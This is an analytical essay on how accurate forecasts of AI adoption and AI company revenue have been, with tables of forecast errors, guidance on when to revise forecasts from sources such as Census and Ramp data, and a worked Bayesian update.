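For business use, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It asked them what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist (reproduced in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*). Their median forecast for 2025 was 4%. The share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so they were in effect forecasting no change. The outcome was 5.7%, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t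 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Firms have forecast their own AI use over the next six months much more accurately, although in 2023 they expected AI use to spread faster than it did. The table lists forecasts with known outcomes, including one from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Todd also checked.

| Segment | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
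|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | ChatGPT's weekly users, end of 2025 (company target) | 1 billion | About 860 million | 16% too high |
| Businesses | US work hours assisted by AI, 2025 (expert panel) | 4% | 5.7% | 30% too low |
| Businesses | US firms using AI, mid-2025 (firms' own plans) | 9% | 9% | About zero |
| Businesses | US firms using AI, July 2026 (firms' own plans) | 22% | Slightly lower | Slightly too high |
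| Both | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Both | Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion | 42% too low |

Only one row in the table covers consumer adoption, and it scores a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI's internal forecast of 122 million consumer subscribers by the end of 2026 can soon be scored and added as a second. Bank analysts have published little that can be scored, since Deutsche Bank gave no numerical forecast with its finding about European ChatGPT subscriptions.

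Executives' longer-range expectations look too low. Yotzov and colleagues argue for surveying executives because knowledge about AI's future uses is scattered, and people tend to know their own part of the economy. Of the firms they surveyed, 69% were using AI, and 75% of executives expected their firm to use it within the next three years. That implies a logit slope of only 0.1 a year, a fifth of the recent slope in the Census data. I would bet on a figure above 75%, though the outcome won't be known until around the end of 2028.

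Several forecasts for the end of 2026 were already too low months before the deadline. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by then, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In the *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* of more than 300 people, mostly founders of AI companies, the median forecast for OpenAI alone was $30 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at close to $50 billion in October.

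The companies also underestimated their own revenue growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic was projecting four times or less. Anthropic grew about seven times, from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion, by the end of July. OpenAI's budget for revenue growth looks too low, but it set its user target too high, so there is no single correction to apply to a company's own numbers.

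The revenue forecasts all concern the same few companies over two years, so their errors are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones, and they don't justify doubling every AI forecast. Todd, who knew about the earlier misses, forecast $225 billion for the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high. Cotra's 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles for December 2026 are $60 billion, $110 billion and $300 billion, a range that allows for a surprise in either direction.

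Evidence from other subjects partly supports using groups of forecasters, but it doesn't justify trusting them blindly on AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions, so a forecaster needn't worry much about which group to ask.

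### When to revise

New data often arrive faster than they become informative. The table gives a sensible minimum interval for each source.

| Source | New figures | When to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, firms using AI | Every two weeks | Every twelve weeks, using the average of six surveys |
| Ramp, businesses paying for AI | Monthly | Every three months, after checking for changes to past figures |
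| Real-Time Population Survey, use at home and at work | Quarterly | Every quarter for the level, every two quarters for the growth rate |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Irregularly | At each announcement, after checking what OpenAI counted |

Measuring the growth rate in the Real-Time Population Survey takes two quarters because of sampling error. With about 5,500 responses a round, chance alone can shift the difference between two rounds by about two percentage points either way, and consumer use has been growing by only about 2.5 points a quarter. The same survey tracks the share of work hours that AI assists, as FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* explains, so forecasters can also use it to update predictions like the expert panel's.

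Some events justify revising a forecast immediately:

- A vendor changes a price, a default setting or a usage limit for most of its customers.
- Two sources with different methods, such as Ramp and the Census Bureau, change direction in the same quarter.
- An interim figure falls outside the range that the forecast implies for that date.
- The newest cohorts of customers leave faster than earlier cohorts did at the same age.

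Other events are usually noise, such as a single Census survey, a company repeating an old round number, or news that a company missed a target nobody outside it had relied on. A change of definition can also look like a fall in demand. Technology shares fell in October 2026 after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when earlier reports had put it at $68 billion. Wheatley cites a source who said the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners and the lower one was net. A forecaster should have checked which definition the question used and left the adoption forecast unchanged.

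The scenarios show how large a revision should be. In the business forecast, the six Census surveys up to late January 2027 should average about 26.1% if growth continues, 27.2% if it speeds up and 24.8% if it slows. If results typically vary by about 0.7 points around each scenario's figure, an actual average of 24.8% is about five and a half times as likely under a slowdown as under continued growth. That result would raise the probability of a slowdown from 15% to about 55% and reduce the probability that growth speeds up almost to zero. If the average is 25.8% instead, continued growth remains by far the most likely scenario and the forecast should barely change.
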